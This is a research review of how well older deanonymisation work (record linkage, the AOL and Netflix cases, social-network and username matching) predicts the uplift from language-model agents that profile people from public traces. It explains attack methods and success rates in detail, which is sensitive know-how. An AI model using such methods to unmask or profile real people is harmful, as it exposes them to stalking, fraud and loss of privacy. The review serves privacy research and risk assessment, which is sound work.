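# Profiling people from public traces with language-model agents: how well earlier deanonymisation research predicts the uplift

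## What profiling from public traces involves and how uplift is measured

Profiling from public traces means collecting what a person has left in the open, such as forum posts, reviews, conference programmes and staff pages, and inferring facts about them from it. When the traces sit under a pseudonym, profiling can lead to deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account (one with a lasting username that does not state its owner's real name) to a real person or to another account of the same person. People did this by hand long before software could help much. Agents, which are language models that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, can now do much of it unattended. Their uplift is how much they add to what a person or an older algorithm could already do.

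### A case done by hand

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of its users' web searches for academic researchers. The file held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). Each account appeared only as a number. AOL took the file down within days, but copies had already spread.

Two New York Times reporters identified AOL user 4417749 from her searches. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, describe searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a named subdivision, and for several people with the same surname. These led the reporters to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who said the searches were hers when a reporter read some of them to her. Zeller said they had found her easily, according to Battelle Media's *NYT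 Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006).

The reporters' work breaks down into five steps, and software has to get through the same ones:

1. Collect the traces. AOL had done this already, because the file kept all of a user's searches under one number.
2. Extract facts from them: here a town, a neighbourhood and a probable surname.
3. Find candidates, meaning real people who might fit. A phone book was enough for a surname in a small town.
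4. Compare the candidates with the facts.
5. Decide whether the best candidate is good enough to name, or abstain, which means returning no match. The reporters settled the matter by asking her. Someone working in secret, or on thousands of targets, cannot do that.

The collecting step matters a lot, but it is easy to overlook in the AOL case because three months of searches already came grouped by user. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission requires it to cut users' histories into "mini-sessions" of at most three queries. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, spent three weeks trying to identify people in a sample of that data. Among the people they identified correctly, the median number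 of mini-sessions correctly linked to each person was one.

Twenty years after the release, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AOL search histories to an agent with web access. They excluded histories in which users had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests. The agent produced 10 identities that the researchers could corroborate against public evidence. That is a striking result for a tool with no custom engineering, but it can't be used to estimate the share of AOL users who could be identified, because the researchers chose the 40 for their clues and nobody knows how many other users left enough clues. The paper therefore reports a count rather than a rate. Its standard of proof is also weaker than the newspaper's, because the searcher confirmed the newspaper's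 identification.

### Three tasks that look alike

The reporters started from an account and looked for its owner. A stalker may know the victim and need to find the account. A fraudster preparing a tailored email may need only a dossier on someone already named on the company website. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also studies a variant in which the attacker wants to know whether two pseudonymous accounts belong to one person. Although all of these tasks use the same kinds of traces, the evidence so far is against treating a good result on one as evidence about the rest.

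In the AOL case, for example, the reporters Barbaro and Zeller correctly named a searcher from a log that would have produced a badly wrong medical profile. Her searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", and a profiler would have concluded that she was ill. She told the reporters that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends.

A system can also be tested on profiling without being tested on identification. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a system that compiles profiles from public social-media data, and tests it on the public data of real participants. The system extracted stated facts with an F1 score of 97.3% (F1 combines precision and recall, both defined below, into one number), and the attributes it inferred scored 4.73 out of 5. These are very good profiles, but the researchers already knew whose data they were using, so the scores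 don't show whether the system could identify an unknown person among many candidates.

For the two remaining tasks, naming an account's owner and finding a known person's account, the Google test is the most useful comparison because one team tried both on the same data. To find known people, d'Entremont and colleagues built profiles of 98,501 individuals from public sources, largely conference programmes, and looked for their searches. They proposed 1,972 matches, of which Google confirmed 93. They also tried to name the people behind 24 mini-sessions or clusters of mini-sessions, and suggested two names. Google did not check these because it accepted only batches of ten or more.

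So the accuracy of the two directions can't be compared. At the success rate the team had when starting from people, 24 attempts would almost certainly have produced nothing either. Throughput is easier to compare. Starting from people produced about 13 suspected matches an hour over 153 hours of testing, while starting from records produced one every 16 hours over 32 hours. This is probably because event programmes supply thousands of names, which a language model can check against the records in bulk, while each promising record needs a separate search of outside sources. The difference in throughput might well change with AOL's long histories.

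### Counting hits, misses and silence

Precision and recall measure how well these methods work. Precision is the share of returned matches that are correct. Recall is the share of findable people who are correctly matched. Suppose a tool receives 100 pseudonymous accounts and a list of named people, the candidate pool, that includes the owner of every account. It returns a match for 50 accounts, 45 of them correct, and returns none for the other 50. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

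That was a closed world, where the right answer is known to be in the pool, but in an open world it may not be. If we add 900 accounts whose owners are not on the list, and the tool wrongly names someone for only 5% of them, it produces 45 more names, all wrong. Recall is still 45%, because the tool still finds 45 of the 100 findable people. Precision drops to 45 out of 95, or 47%, even though the tool has not changed. A precision figure from a closed-world experiment can therefore greatly overstate how precise a method would be in an open world.

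Ko and colleagues ran one experiment with a supplied pool of candidates and one without. The first was a matching task on film ratings, in which exactly one of 1,000 records was the right answer. The second used the AOL logs, and the agent had to build its own pool from the web.

Letting agents abstain when they are unsure raises precision but lowers recall. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had agents try to identify the subjects of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, and sorted the responses into correct names, false positives, generic answers that named nobody in particular, and no candidate. When they kept only the names that a model had marked as high-confidence, precision for the six strongest configurations with web search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. The filter also removed some correct identifications, keeping between 17% and 92% of them depending on the model.

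Matches are harder to score outside the laboratory. Of the 1,972 matches that d'Entremont and colleagues proposed, 93 were right, 1,118 were wrong and 761 had no clear outcome, often because the searcher had not signed in. Precision is 4.7% if every unclear case counts as a miss, or 5.7% if the proposals that Google could not judge at all are left out. The team found 93 of 98,501 people, or 0.094%, which is a lower bound on recall because some of those people may have left no usable searches in the sample.

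In the same test, precision was 11.3% when a team member reviewed the model's proposals before submission and 5.2% when nobody did, but the unreviewed workflow found a larger share of its targets (0.122% against 0.045%). The two workflows had different targets and the team was improving its methods as it went, so the review step may not explain the whole gap. A real attacker would not have had Google's help, and would have held a list of 1,972 names with no reliable way to tell which 93 were good.

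### Uplift over what?

A tool can give uplift by lowering the cost of reaching the same accuracy, raising accuracy for the same cost, or reducing the skill its user needs. It can do one of these without the others. Ko and colleagues' film-rating experiment is a smaller rerun of the Netflix Prize attack, the best-known demonstration that "anonymous" ratings can identify people. Given eight noisy ratings, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right record 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% to 98.8% for the original hand-built algorithm, so the uplift in accuracy was negligible. The agent still reduced the skill needed, because it worked from general instructions in plain English, whereas specialists had to design the algorithm's weights and tolerances. With only two ratings, the GPT-5 agent was also more accurate, at 79.2% compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the algorithm, but an agent running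 Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%.

The answer also depends on who or what the tool is up against.

Measured uplift is usually largest when the new tool is compared with an older algorithm. Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method to match LinkedIn profiles with accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. At 99% precision, it reached 0.1% recall and their language-model pipeline reached 45.1%. They claim much less uplift over a skilled investigator, because such a person would recognise the same signals their models use, and they write that the gain is mainly in cost. Both claims can be true because the old method needs structured data, such as ratings or job titles, and does poorly on free text that a person can read.

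Comparisons across decades are also difficult because public data has changed along with the tools. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports that agents working from location data identified 72% of the cases where an unambiguous answer was possible, while an attack from 2007 succeeded on about 5% of its subjects. The two percentages have different denominators. The paper also attributes the low 2007 figure to the address-lookup software and directories of the time, so better public data, rather than the use of agents, explains some of the gap. The researchers did not measure how a human analyst would do on the same cases.

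Human baselines come mostly from tests in which statistical agencies and companies hire people to attack their own data. D'Entremont and colleagues summarise several. In one, for the UK's Office for National Statistics, researchers spent about three hours searching the web for each of 50 people known to be in a labour survey. They correctly matched 6 of them from open information, and 12 once they had bought commercial data. In another, 30 members of the office's staff attacked census outputs in their spare time. They made 81 claims, typically after 5 to 30 minutes of work, and 49% were correct. This success rate was much higher than in the first test, but 59 of the claims concerned family and friends, so knowing the target seems to help as much as a good deal of training.

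Figures for uplift are hardest to find for untrained strangers. Measuring it would take a trial in which novices investigate the same targets with and without an agent, but the agent studies above compare their systems with algorithms or with estimates of human effort. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) also found no open benchmark in general use for agents that investigate public sources.

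### Three predictions that can come apart

Older research on deanonymisation made three separate predictions, which people often treat as one. The first was that a few ordinary facts would be enough to single out most people. The second was that accuracy would fall at scale, because a larger pool contains more lookalikes and any name returned for someone who is not in the pool is wrong. The third was that the work would stay expensive. That expense is the basis of practical obscurity, the protection people have because public facts about them are costly to find and combine. Ko and colleagues emphasise cost most, arguing that anonymisation held up "not because re-identification was impossible, but because it was costly".

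How well the older research predicted the uplift from agents has to be judged separately for identifiability, accuracy at scale and cost, because any of these predictions can fail while the others hold. The AOL case supports the prediction about identifiability but provides almost no evidence about scale, since it is one confirmed person among 657,426 accounts. In the Google test, cost was a low barrier. Each confirmed match took about three hours and €105 of labour, including planning but not Google's checking. Accuracy remained a barrier, with roughly one proposed name in twenty correct. A slow, expensive method that was nearly always right would show the reverse pattern, and would threaten a few valuable targets instead of everybody.

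## Record linkage and how few facts single out a person

The idea that a few ordinary facts can single out most people grew out of record linkage, the task of deciding whether records in different datasets describe the same person. Medical researchers and government statisticians developed it to join files they already held. Their way of weighing evidence applies to any system that compares a candidate with a set of clues, whether from a marriage register or a forum.

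### Scoring a pair of records

*Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) described a program that matched births in British Columbia with the parents' marriages, to provide family histories for research on hereditary disease. The data covered 34,138 births from 1955 and 114,471 marriages from the ten years up to 1955. No field was fully reliable. Surname spellings varied, first and middle names changed places, and people misstated their ages and birthplaces. About one true pair in ten disagreed somewhere, so requiring perfect agreement would have missed many families.

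They scored each field by how much more often it agrees in true pairs than in accidental ones. In the notation that later became standard, m is the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Errors and changes over time keep m below 1. For a particular value, u is roughly how common that value is, so a shared birthplace of Switzerland counted for far more than a shared birthplace of British Columbia.

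The weight for a field is log₂(m/u) if the two records agree on it and log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative, if they disagree. A field missing from either record gets zero. The program added up the weights. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is a true match, and ten points multiply them by about 1,000.

Even an unreliable field can help under this scheme. In a sample of 2,174 true pairs, adding the couple's stated ages cut the number of false links from 26 to 4. Newcombe and colleagues estimated that the program found 98.3% of the true links and that 0.7% of its links were false. Public traces rarely offer data this good, though. Birth and marriage records both carried the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name, and nearly 80% of those surname pairs occurred only once in the marriage file.

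### Three clues and two pools

Suppose a pseudonymous account mentions a city, an occupation and a hobby, and a named candidate agrees on all three. The values of m and u below are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.81 | −3.32 |
| Occupation | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | +8.64 | −2.32 |
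| Hobby | 0.6 | 0.005 | 120 | +6.91 | −1.31 |

The three agreements add up to 25.36 points, which multiplies the odds by 900 × 400 × 120, or 43.2 million. Whether that is conclusive depends on the starting odds. In a pool of 89,000 people that includes the right one, the odds on any given candidate start at 1 to 88,999. The three agreements raise them to about 485 to 1.

In a pool of 100 million, the same evidence gives odds of only about 0.4 to 1, so the candidate is probably the wrong person. The three values of u multiply to one in 100 million, so we should expect about one stranger in the pool to fit all three clues by chance, while the right person fits all three only 43% of the time. Both results assume a closed world, and any doubt about that assumption lowers them further.

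Enlarging the pool from 89,000 people to 100 million subtracts about ten points, so one more fact as telling as the city would restore the original odds. Newcombe and colleagues warned that false links would increase in direct proportion to the size of the marriage file, and proposed adding fields such as the couple's cities of birth.

Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true pairs and among false ones. But facts about people tend to be correlated. If the city is known for one industry, perhaps 2% of its residents have the occupation instead of 0.2%, and agreement on occupation then multiplies the odds by 40 instead of 400. In the smaller pool, the final odds drop from 485 to 1 to about 49 to 1. If one in ten of those workers also has the hobby, they drop to 2.4 to 1. Clues that rarely occur together raise the odds by more than the simple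 product.

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, acknowledged that the weights can no longer be interpreted as probabilities when independence fails, but they believed that linkage itself would be "quite robust" as long as the files held enough identifying information. That is plausible for ranking, since the right candidate may well stay at the top of the list. It is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to name that candidate, because the stated odds in the example were wrong by a factor of 200.

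### Thresholds, reviewers and blocks

Fellegi and Sunter, who worked at Canada's statistical bureau, were mainly interested in how to use the scores. Their rule allows three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. The user chooses tolerable error rates for linking records of different people and for rejecting a match between records of the same person. These rates determine an upper and a lower threshold. Pairs scoring above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and pairs in between are possible links, which a person reviews.

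Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided than theirs, which mattered because manual review was the expensive part. A candidate who matches the account above on city and occupation but not on hobby scores about 17 points, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of a match in the pool of 89,000. A statistical office would pass that pair to a clerk, but software working alone has to search for more evidence, choose an answer without enough evidence, or leave the pair undecided.

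The error rates in this theory are shares of pairs, so a low rate can mislead anyone searching a large pool. For each person sought, a rule that wrongly links one non-matching pair in a million produces about 0.09 false links in a pool of 89,000 and 100 in a pool of 100 million.

Large files are also slow to compare. Two files of 100,000 records each contain ten billion possible pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter considered too many for any computer of the time to compare economically. The usual solution, called blocking, is to compare only records that share some easily sorted feature. Newcombe and colleagues used a phonetic code for each spouse's surname, so that most spelling variants ended up in the same block. Their computer made about one comparison every three seconds, so comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken about 370 years.

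Blocking misses any true pair whose records fall in different blocks, however well everything else agrees. In British Columbia, the program missed 1.6% of the true links because spelling differences changed the phonetic code, and these made up nearly all of the links it missed.

Automation of this kind brought large uplift long before language models. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, compares matching by hand with computer-assisted matching in 1988 and 1990. Matching by hand took 3,000 clerks six months, and 5% of the matches were false. In 1990 a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks needed six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. If the workloads were similar, clerical labour fell by a factor of sixty. However, both the clerks and the computer worked from prepared records, in which somebody had already put the facts into fields.

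### How many people share the same facts

Privacy researchers later counted how many people have a given set of facts in common. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census counts to estimate that 87% of Americans had a combination of ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex that nobody else had. That figure became the best-known number in the field. The estimate dropped to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county.

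Sweeney's 87% estimate is probably too high. She had census counts of residents in each age band, but not their birthdays, so she compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6, or 4,380. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents in that band, she counted them all as unique, and if it had more she counted none. But if 4,380 people were spread at random over the 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have one that nobody else shared.

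Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for shared birthdays. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, and births are spread evenly over the year, the expected share whose birthday is unique in the group is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. That gives 95% for a group of 20, 76% for a group of 100 and 37% for a group of 365. For the whole country, the method gave the share of people with a unique combination of sex, ZIP code and full birth date as 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990.

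Golle could not explain the difference from Sweeney's result, but suspected that the 1990 tables were partly responsible. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule seems a likelier cause. It would also explain why the two results are much closer for counties, where Golle found 15%. At the county level, the rule also misses many people who are unique within large age bands, which partly offsets its overcounting.

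The difference between 63% and 87% hardly matters to anyone worried about a hospital file. More relevant to pseudonymous accounts is Golle's finding that only 0.2% of people are unique by ZIP code, sex and year of birth, without the full date. Half of those under 50 share all three with about 200 people or more. Forum users often mention their age and home town but much more rarely their full date of birth, so the 63% and 87% figures don't apply to them directly. Other kinds of facts have to make their accounts unique.

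Records of behaviour can supply the few facts needed to single out a person. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone-location data on 1.5 million people, with times recorded to the hour and places to the nearest antenna, in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013). Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. The Netflix Prize attack showed that a few film ratings can also single out a person.

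The exact percentage varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone records from Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. The number of people in the dataset matters less than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) found that three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in one of a million. Two points singled out 69% of people in the larger dataset.

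Critics of these studies reasonably objected that most published datasets are samples, so a record that is unique in the dataset may also match someone outside it, and an attacker can never be sure of having found the right person. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) quantifies this uncertainty. Its model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and how attributes vary together, then estimates p, the probability that a random person has exactly the attributes in a given record. In a population of n people, the record is unique with probability (1−p)ⁿ⁻¹.

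Using the model, Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract extends this figure to all Americans. They also tested the model on populations in which they knew which records were unique. In US census data, about 5% of the records with a predicted likelihood of uniqueness above 95% were not unique. This largely answers the objection about samples, at least where the sample is random or properly weighted.

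It does not account for errors in what the attacker knows. If each of the 15 attributes independently agrees in 95% of true pairs, which would be very good for facts gathered from public traces, all 15 will agree in only 46% of true pairs. A method that tolerates a few disagreements, as Newcombe's did, can recover many of the rest, but it also produces more false matches.

### From a unique record to a name

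A unique record is still anonymous until somebody can attach a name to it. To do that, an attacker needs a second dataset that includes the same person by name and holds the same fields in comparable form. Sweeney bought such a dataset for $20, the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) recounts how she used a voter list to find the state governor's records in a supposedly anonymous medical database of more than 135,000 people.

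This match was less certain than it looked. Rocher and colleagues estimate that the governor, William Weld, had a 58% chance of being the only person with his ZIP code, birth date and sex. The match had a higher chance of being right, 77%, because an attacker choosing between two people with the same details would still pick the right one half the time. If the medical file had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

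Sweeney later ran a larger test on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their genetic and health data. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles Sweeney's team reviewed gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of these, or 42%. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* reports that 84% to 97% of the names were correct, and according to Schneier, the higher figure counts nicknames as correct.

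By Golle's estimate, roughly 365 of those 579 people should have been unique in their ZIP codes, so about a third of the people who could have been singled out were not named. Gaps in the named data probably explain much of this, since a volunteer who has never registered to vote, or has since moved, may have no matching record. The method requires a second dataset to link to. The review *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published way of re-identifying people in health data when the host blocks links to outside sources and restricts access to approved researchers.

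### How often real attacks worked

Recorded re-identification attacks have succeeded less often than estimates of uniqueness can suggest. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, or 34% in the health studies. The 95% confidence intervals were very wide, at 5% to 48% for all the attacks and 0% to 74% for those on health data.

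These averages are a poor guide to anyone's risk, because the success rates behind them often reflect what the attacker was trying to prove. They combine the results of an expert witness who identified 18 of 20 cancer patients with those of the AOL reporters, who had no reason to continue after naming one searcher. The high rates also came from small databases, and no attack re-identified a large share of the people in a big one. El Emam and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty may be the reason, or that the owners of large databases may protect them better.

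Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that the owner had de-identified to an accepted standard. One was a test for the US health department, using records prepared under the "Safe Harbor" rule of the health privacy law HIPAA. Researchers correctly identified 2 people out of 15,000, or 0.013%. Among other things, the rule removes the day and month of birth and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, the details that had made the voter list so useful. Given Golle's figures for year of birth, we would expect a very low success rate.

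The reviewers all had a stake in de-identification because they did consulting work on it, and El Emam and colleagues' *Correction* (2015) added that El Emam had founded a company in that business. The low figure came from the government's test, not their own work, but a single test is weak evidence. Evidence on patients remains limited. Behre and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few re-identification attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data. They cite an earlier count of 30 successful attacks of all kinds published between 2011 and 2016.

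### What this predicts for pseudonymous accounts

On this evidence, someone who posts a lot has usually revealed enough to be identified. Singling out one person among 100 million with even odds of being right takes about 27 points of weight, and the city, occupation and hobby in the example added up to 25. Facts that overlap add less than the sum of their separate weights, but somebody who has posted for years has usually revealed far more than three facts.

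The older methods could make little use of such an account. They need columns for facts such as city and occupation in both files, and names in one of them, whereas a forum account contains jokes about the commute and complaints about a manager. Lermen and colleagues give much the same explanation for why pseudonymous accounts stayed largely safe for so long. The prediction is therefore that accounts should remain hard to match at scale until somebody can turn their text into comparable fields with little effort and find named records to compare them with. Language models can now do the first of these.

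## Linking accounts across sites before language models

Before language models, researchers linked accounts mostly by using structured data rather than free text. This data included film ratings, friend lists, group memberships, usernames and the locations attached to posts. Such traces are often very distinctive, and attacks based on them did well on test data but much worse on something close to a whole social network.

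### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million-dollar prize for improving its recommendations. It had removed everything except the films, ratings and dates. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because the file was a small sample and some of the data had been altered. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record.

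Their algorithm starts with a few films that the target has rated, along with approximate ratings and dates. It scores every record in the file by how well it matches these details. Rare films count for more, because the weight of a film is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 raters therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. This is a milder version of the match weights used in record linkage, which would make the ratio more than five.

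The algorithm also tolerates mistakes. For each film, the credit for the rating and for the date shrinks gradually the further each is from the value in the record. A rating that is off by one star keeps about half its credit, and a date that is off by two weeks keeps about 63%. A completely wrong fact lowers the right record's score but doesn't rule the record out.

Finally, the algorithm divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, it returns no match. A high score is weak evidence when another record scores nearly as high, and Netflix had released the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the target might well be missing. To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually found the record when it was there and returned no match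 when it was not.

How often a record could be singled out depended on what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
| --- | --- |
| 2 ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Even when two ratings were not enough, they typically left the equivalent of about eight candidates out of 480,189.

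Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a bound on how many facts an attacker needs as the pool grows. Suppose that no stranger's record agrees with more than half of the target's. A randomly chosen fact about the target then fits a given stranger with probability at most 1/2, and m such facts all fit with probability at most (1/2)ᵐ. In a pool of N records, the expected number of strangers who fit all m facts is at most N × (1/2)ᵐ. Keeping that number below 0.01 takes 26 facts for the Netflix file and 36 for a pool a thousand times as large. This is a worst-case bound, and eight ratings were nearly always enough in practice. But it suggests that a large pool does little to stop an attacker who has plenty of accurate facts.

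The percentages in the table come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the "known" ratings from the Netflix records themselves and added errors. A real attacker has to get those ratings from another source, so they also tried IMDb, where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. They used only a few dozen IMDb users because the site's terms restricted automated collection. They matched two users to Netflix records, whose match scores were 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up's. For nearly all the other users, the gap was 2 or less.

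Nobody confirmed the two matches, although gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Two matches is not obviously a poor result, because even if there were 40 IMDb users and all of them subscribed to Netflix, we would expect only about five to be in the released file. Still, two matches are too few to estimate what share of IMDb users the attack would identify, as the researchers pointed out. The well-known 99% figure is the chance of finding a person's record when it is in the file and the attacker has eight mostly accurate ratings.

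### Friends, groups and usernames

Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried to identify people purely from who was connected to whom, in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009). They used the contacts of 3.3 million users of the photo site Flickr to identify people in a network of 224,000 Twitter users containing only the connections between them. They began with 150 "seeds", people whose accounts on both sites they already knew.

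From there, the algorithm takes an unmatched user on one site and looks for the user on the other site who is connected to the most known counterparts of that person's contacts. It adjusts for very popular accounts, applies the same gap test as the Netflix attack, and keeps a match only if searching in the other direction gives the same pair. Each new match helps find the next one. In trials on parts of a real network, the process stopped after a few dozen correct matches when there were too few seeds, and spread widely when there were enough. The threshold was somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds, though it depends heavily on the network. People who openly link their own accounts are one source of seeds, and the later method in *An efficient reconciliation algorithm for social networks* (2013) starts from them.

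Narayanan and Shmatikov checked their algorithm against about 27,000 known pairs of accounts. With well-connected users weighted more heavily, it matched 30.8% correctly, matched 12.1% wrongly and left 57% unmatched. They describe this as a 12% error rate, but about 28% of the matches the algorithm returned were wrong. The result is still impressive, given that less than 15% of these users' relationships overlapped between the two sites. Of the wrong matches, 41% were to a direct contact of the right person. The main practical obstacle is that the attacker needs a copy of both networks.

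The combination of groups a person belongs to can also identify them. For *A Practical Attack to De-anonymize Social Network Users* (2010), Wondracek, Holz and colleagues collected the member lists of 6,574 groups on Xing, a business network with about eight million members. Of the 1.8 million people in these groups, 42% had a combination of memberships that nobody else shared. For 90%, the combination narrowed the candidates to fewer than 2,912 people. The uniquely identifiable people made up only about 9% of the whole network, because most Xing members were not in any of these groups.

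Wondracek and colleagues also tested the attack on 26 volunteers, using a browser weakness that let a website check which pages a visitor had opened. They identified 15 volunteers and found no trace of group activity for the other 11. Group membership alone would not have been enough to identify most of the 15, since it left a median of 570 candidates for 11 of them and a median of about 30,000 for the other four. The researchers could then check the candidates one by one because the browser history also showed whether the visitor had opened pages specific to a particular user, a way to confirm guesses that most attackers lack.

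Usernames are the simplest trace, since many people reuse them. Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011), in *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, estimated how likely a stranger is to pick the same username. They trained a model on 10 million usernames from Google and eBay to predict each character from those before it, which gives every username a probability P. They expressed this probability in bits, as −log₂P, so each extra bit means the username is half as likely.

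*How Unique and Traceable Are Usernames?* counts a username as unique among a billion people if it has more than about 30 bits of information. Between 75% and more than 95% of usernames passed, depending on the list, but this threshold is low. The paper gives the probability that two identical usernames belong to the same person as 1/((W−1)P+1), where W is the size of the population and P is the estimated probability of the username. With a billion people, that is only 52% at 30 bits but 97% at 35 bits, which is roughly the average for Google and eBay usernames.

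People who change their username often change it only slightly. Pairs of different usernames belonging to one person differed by 4.2 single-character edits on average, compared with 12 for random pairs. In a test that mixed 10,000 linked pairs with 10,000 unlinked ones, the best method could recover about 71% of the linked pairs before its precision fell below that of the other methods. Usernames can also directly reveal a person's name, and 70% of those on Google profiles contained the owner's first name or surname.

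### Overlap between the traces

A distinctive trace on one site helps link accounts only if the same person leaves a similar trace on the other. Goga, Lei and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites*, tested this by searching for the Twitter accounts of people who used Flickr or the review site Yelp in five American urban areas, comparing where, when and what people posted. They used the sites' friend-finding tools and a list of email addresses to establish which accounts belonged to the same person, so the test did not depend on people who had linked their own accounts.

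In the collection, 91% of Twitter accounts and 96% of Flickr accounts had posted from a combination of ZIP codes that no other account shared. Using location to match accounts across sites was much harder. In San Francisco, with a threshold that let through 1% of the wrong accounts, the right Twitter account passed for 60% of Flickr users and 42% of Yelp users. There were about 75,000 Twitter accounts to choose from, so about 750 wrong accounts also passed for each person sought.

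The people who were hard to find had mostly posted from different places on the two sites. In 95% of cases where the right account ranked below 7,500th, the two accounts had no location in common. With three locations in common, the right account had an 80% chance of ranking in the top 750 and a 47% chance of ranking in the top 50. Matching by timing showed the same pattern even more sharply. It found only 13% of the accounts overall, because few people used apps that posted to both sites at once, but anyone with more than four simultaneous posts ranked first. Matching by wording, which was tested in a simple form, found 10% or less.

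Goga and colleagues thought it "unrealistic to expect such attacks to work reliably in a fully automated fashion". They expected software to produce a shortlist and a person to sift through it. Their prediction depends on software being unable to read, perhaps more than any other in this literature, but a language model can now do the sifting.

### From small samples to a whole network

High scores on small pools were common in this period. *Large-Scale Parallel Matching of Social Network Profiles* (2019) describes an earlier test on about 2,000 Twitter users and 9,000 Facebook users, where a method achieved perfect precision and 80% recall. The method worked only among the contacts of a known user. An attacker who can narrow the search that far may do equally well, but the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work across all of Facebook.

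Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, tried to find out what would happen on all of Facebook. They matched Twitter profiles to Facebook profiles using public names, usernames, locations, photos and friends. They argue that a useful attribute needs four properties:

- Availability: both profiles show it.
- Consistency: the person gives the same or a similar value on both sites.
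- Non-impersonability: other people can't easily copy it.
- Discriminability: no stranger's profile has a value that is just as similar.

If a method relies on one attribute, its recall is availability multiplied by consistency. If nobody has more than one matching profile, its precision is at most recall/(recall + 1 − D), where D is the share of people for whom no stranger's profile is similar enough to be accepted as a match. D falls as the network grows, but the first three properties don't depend on the network's size.

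About 77% of people in the test used similar real names on Twitter and Facebook, so matching by name can give a recall of 77%. But for 60% of the Twitter profiles, a stranger on Facebook had exactly the same name. D is therefore at most 40%, and the precision of matching by name alone can't exceed 0.77/(0.77 + 0.60), or 56%. Only 25% of the Twitter profiles had exactly the same username as a stranger on Facebook, which fits reasonably well with the estimates by Perito and colleagues. However, only 38% of people used similar usernames on both sites.

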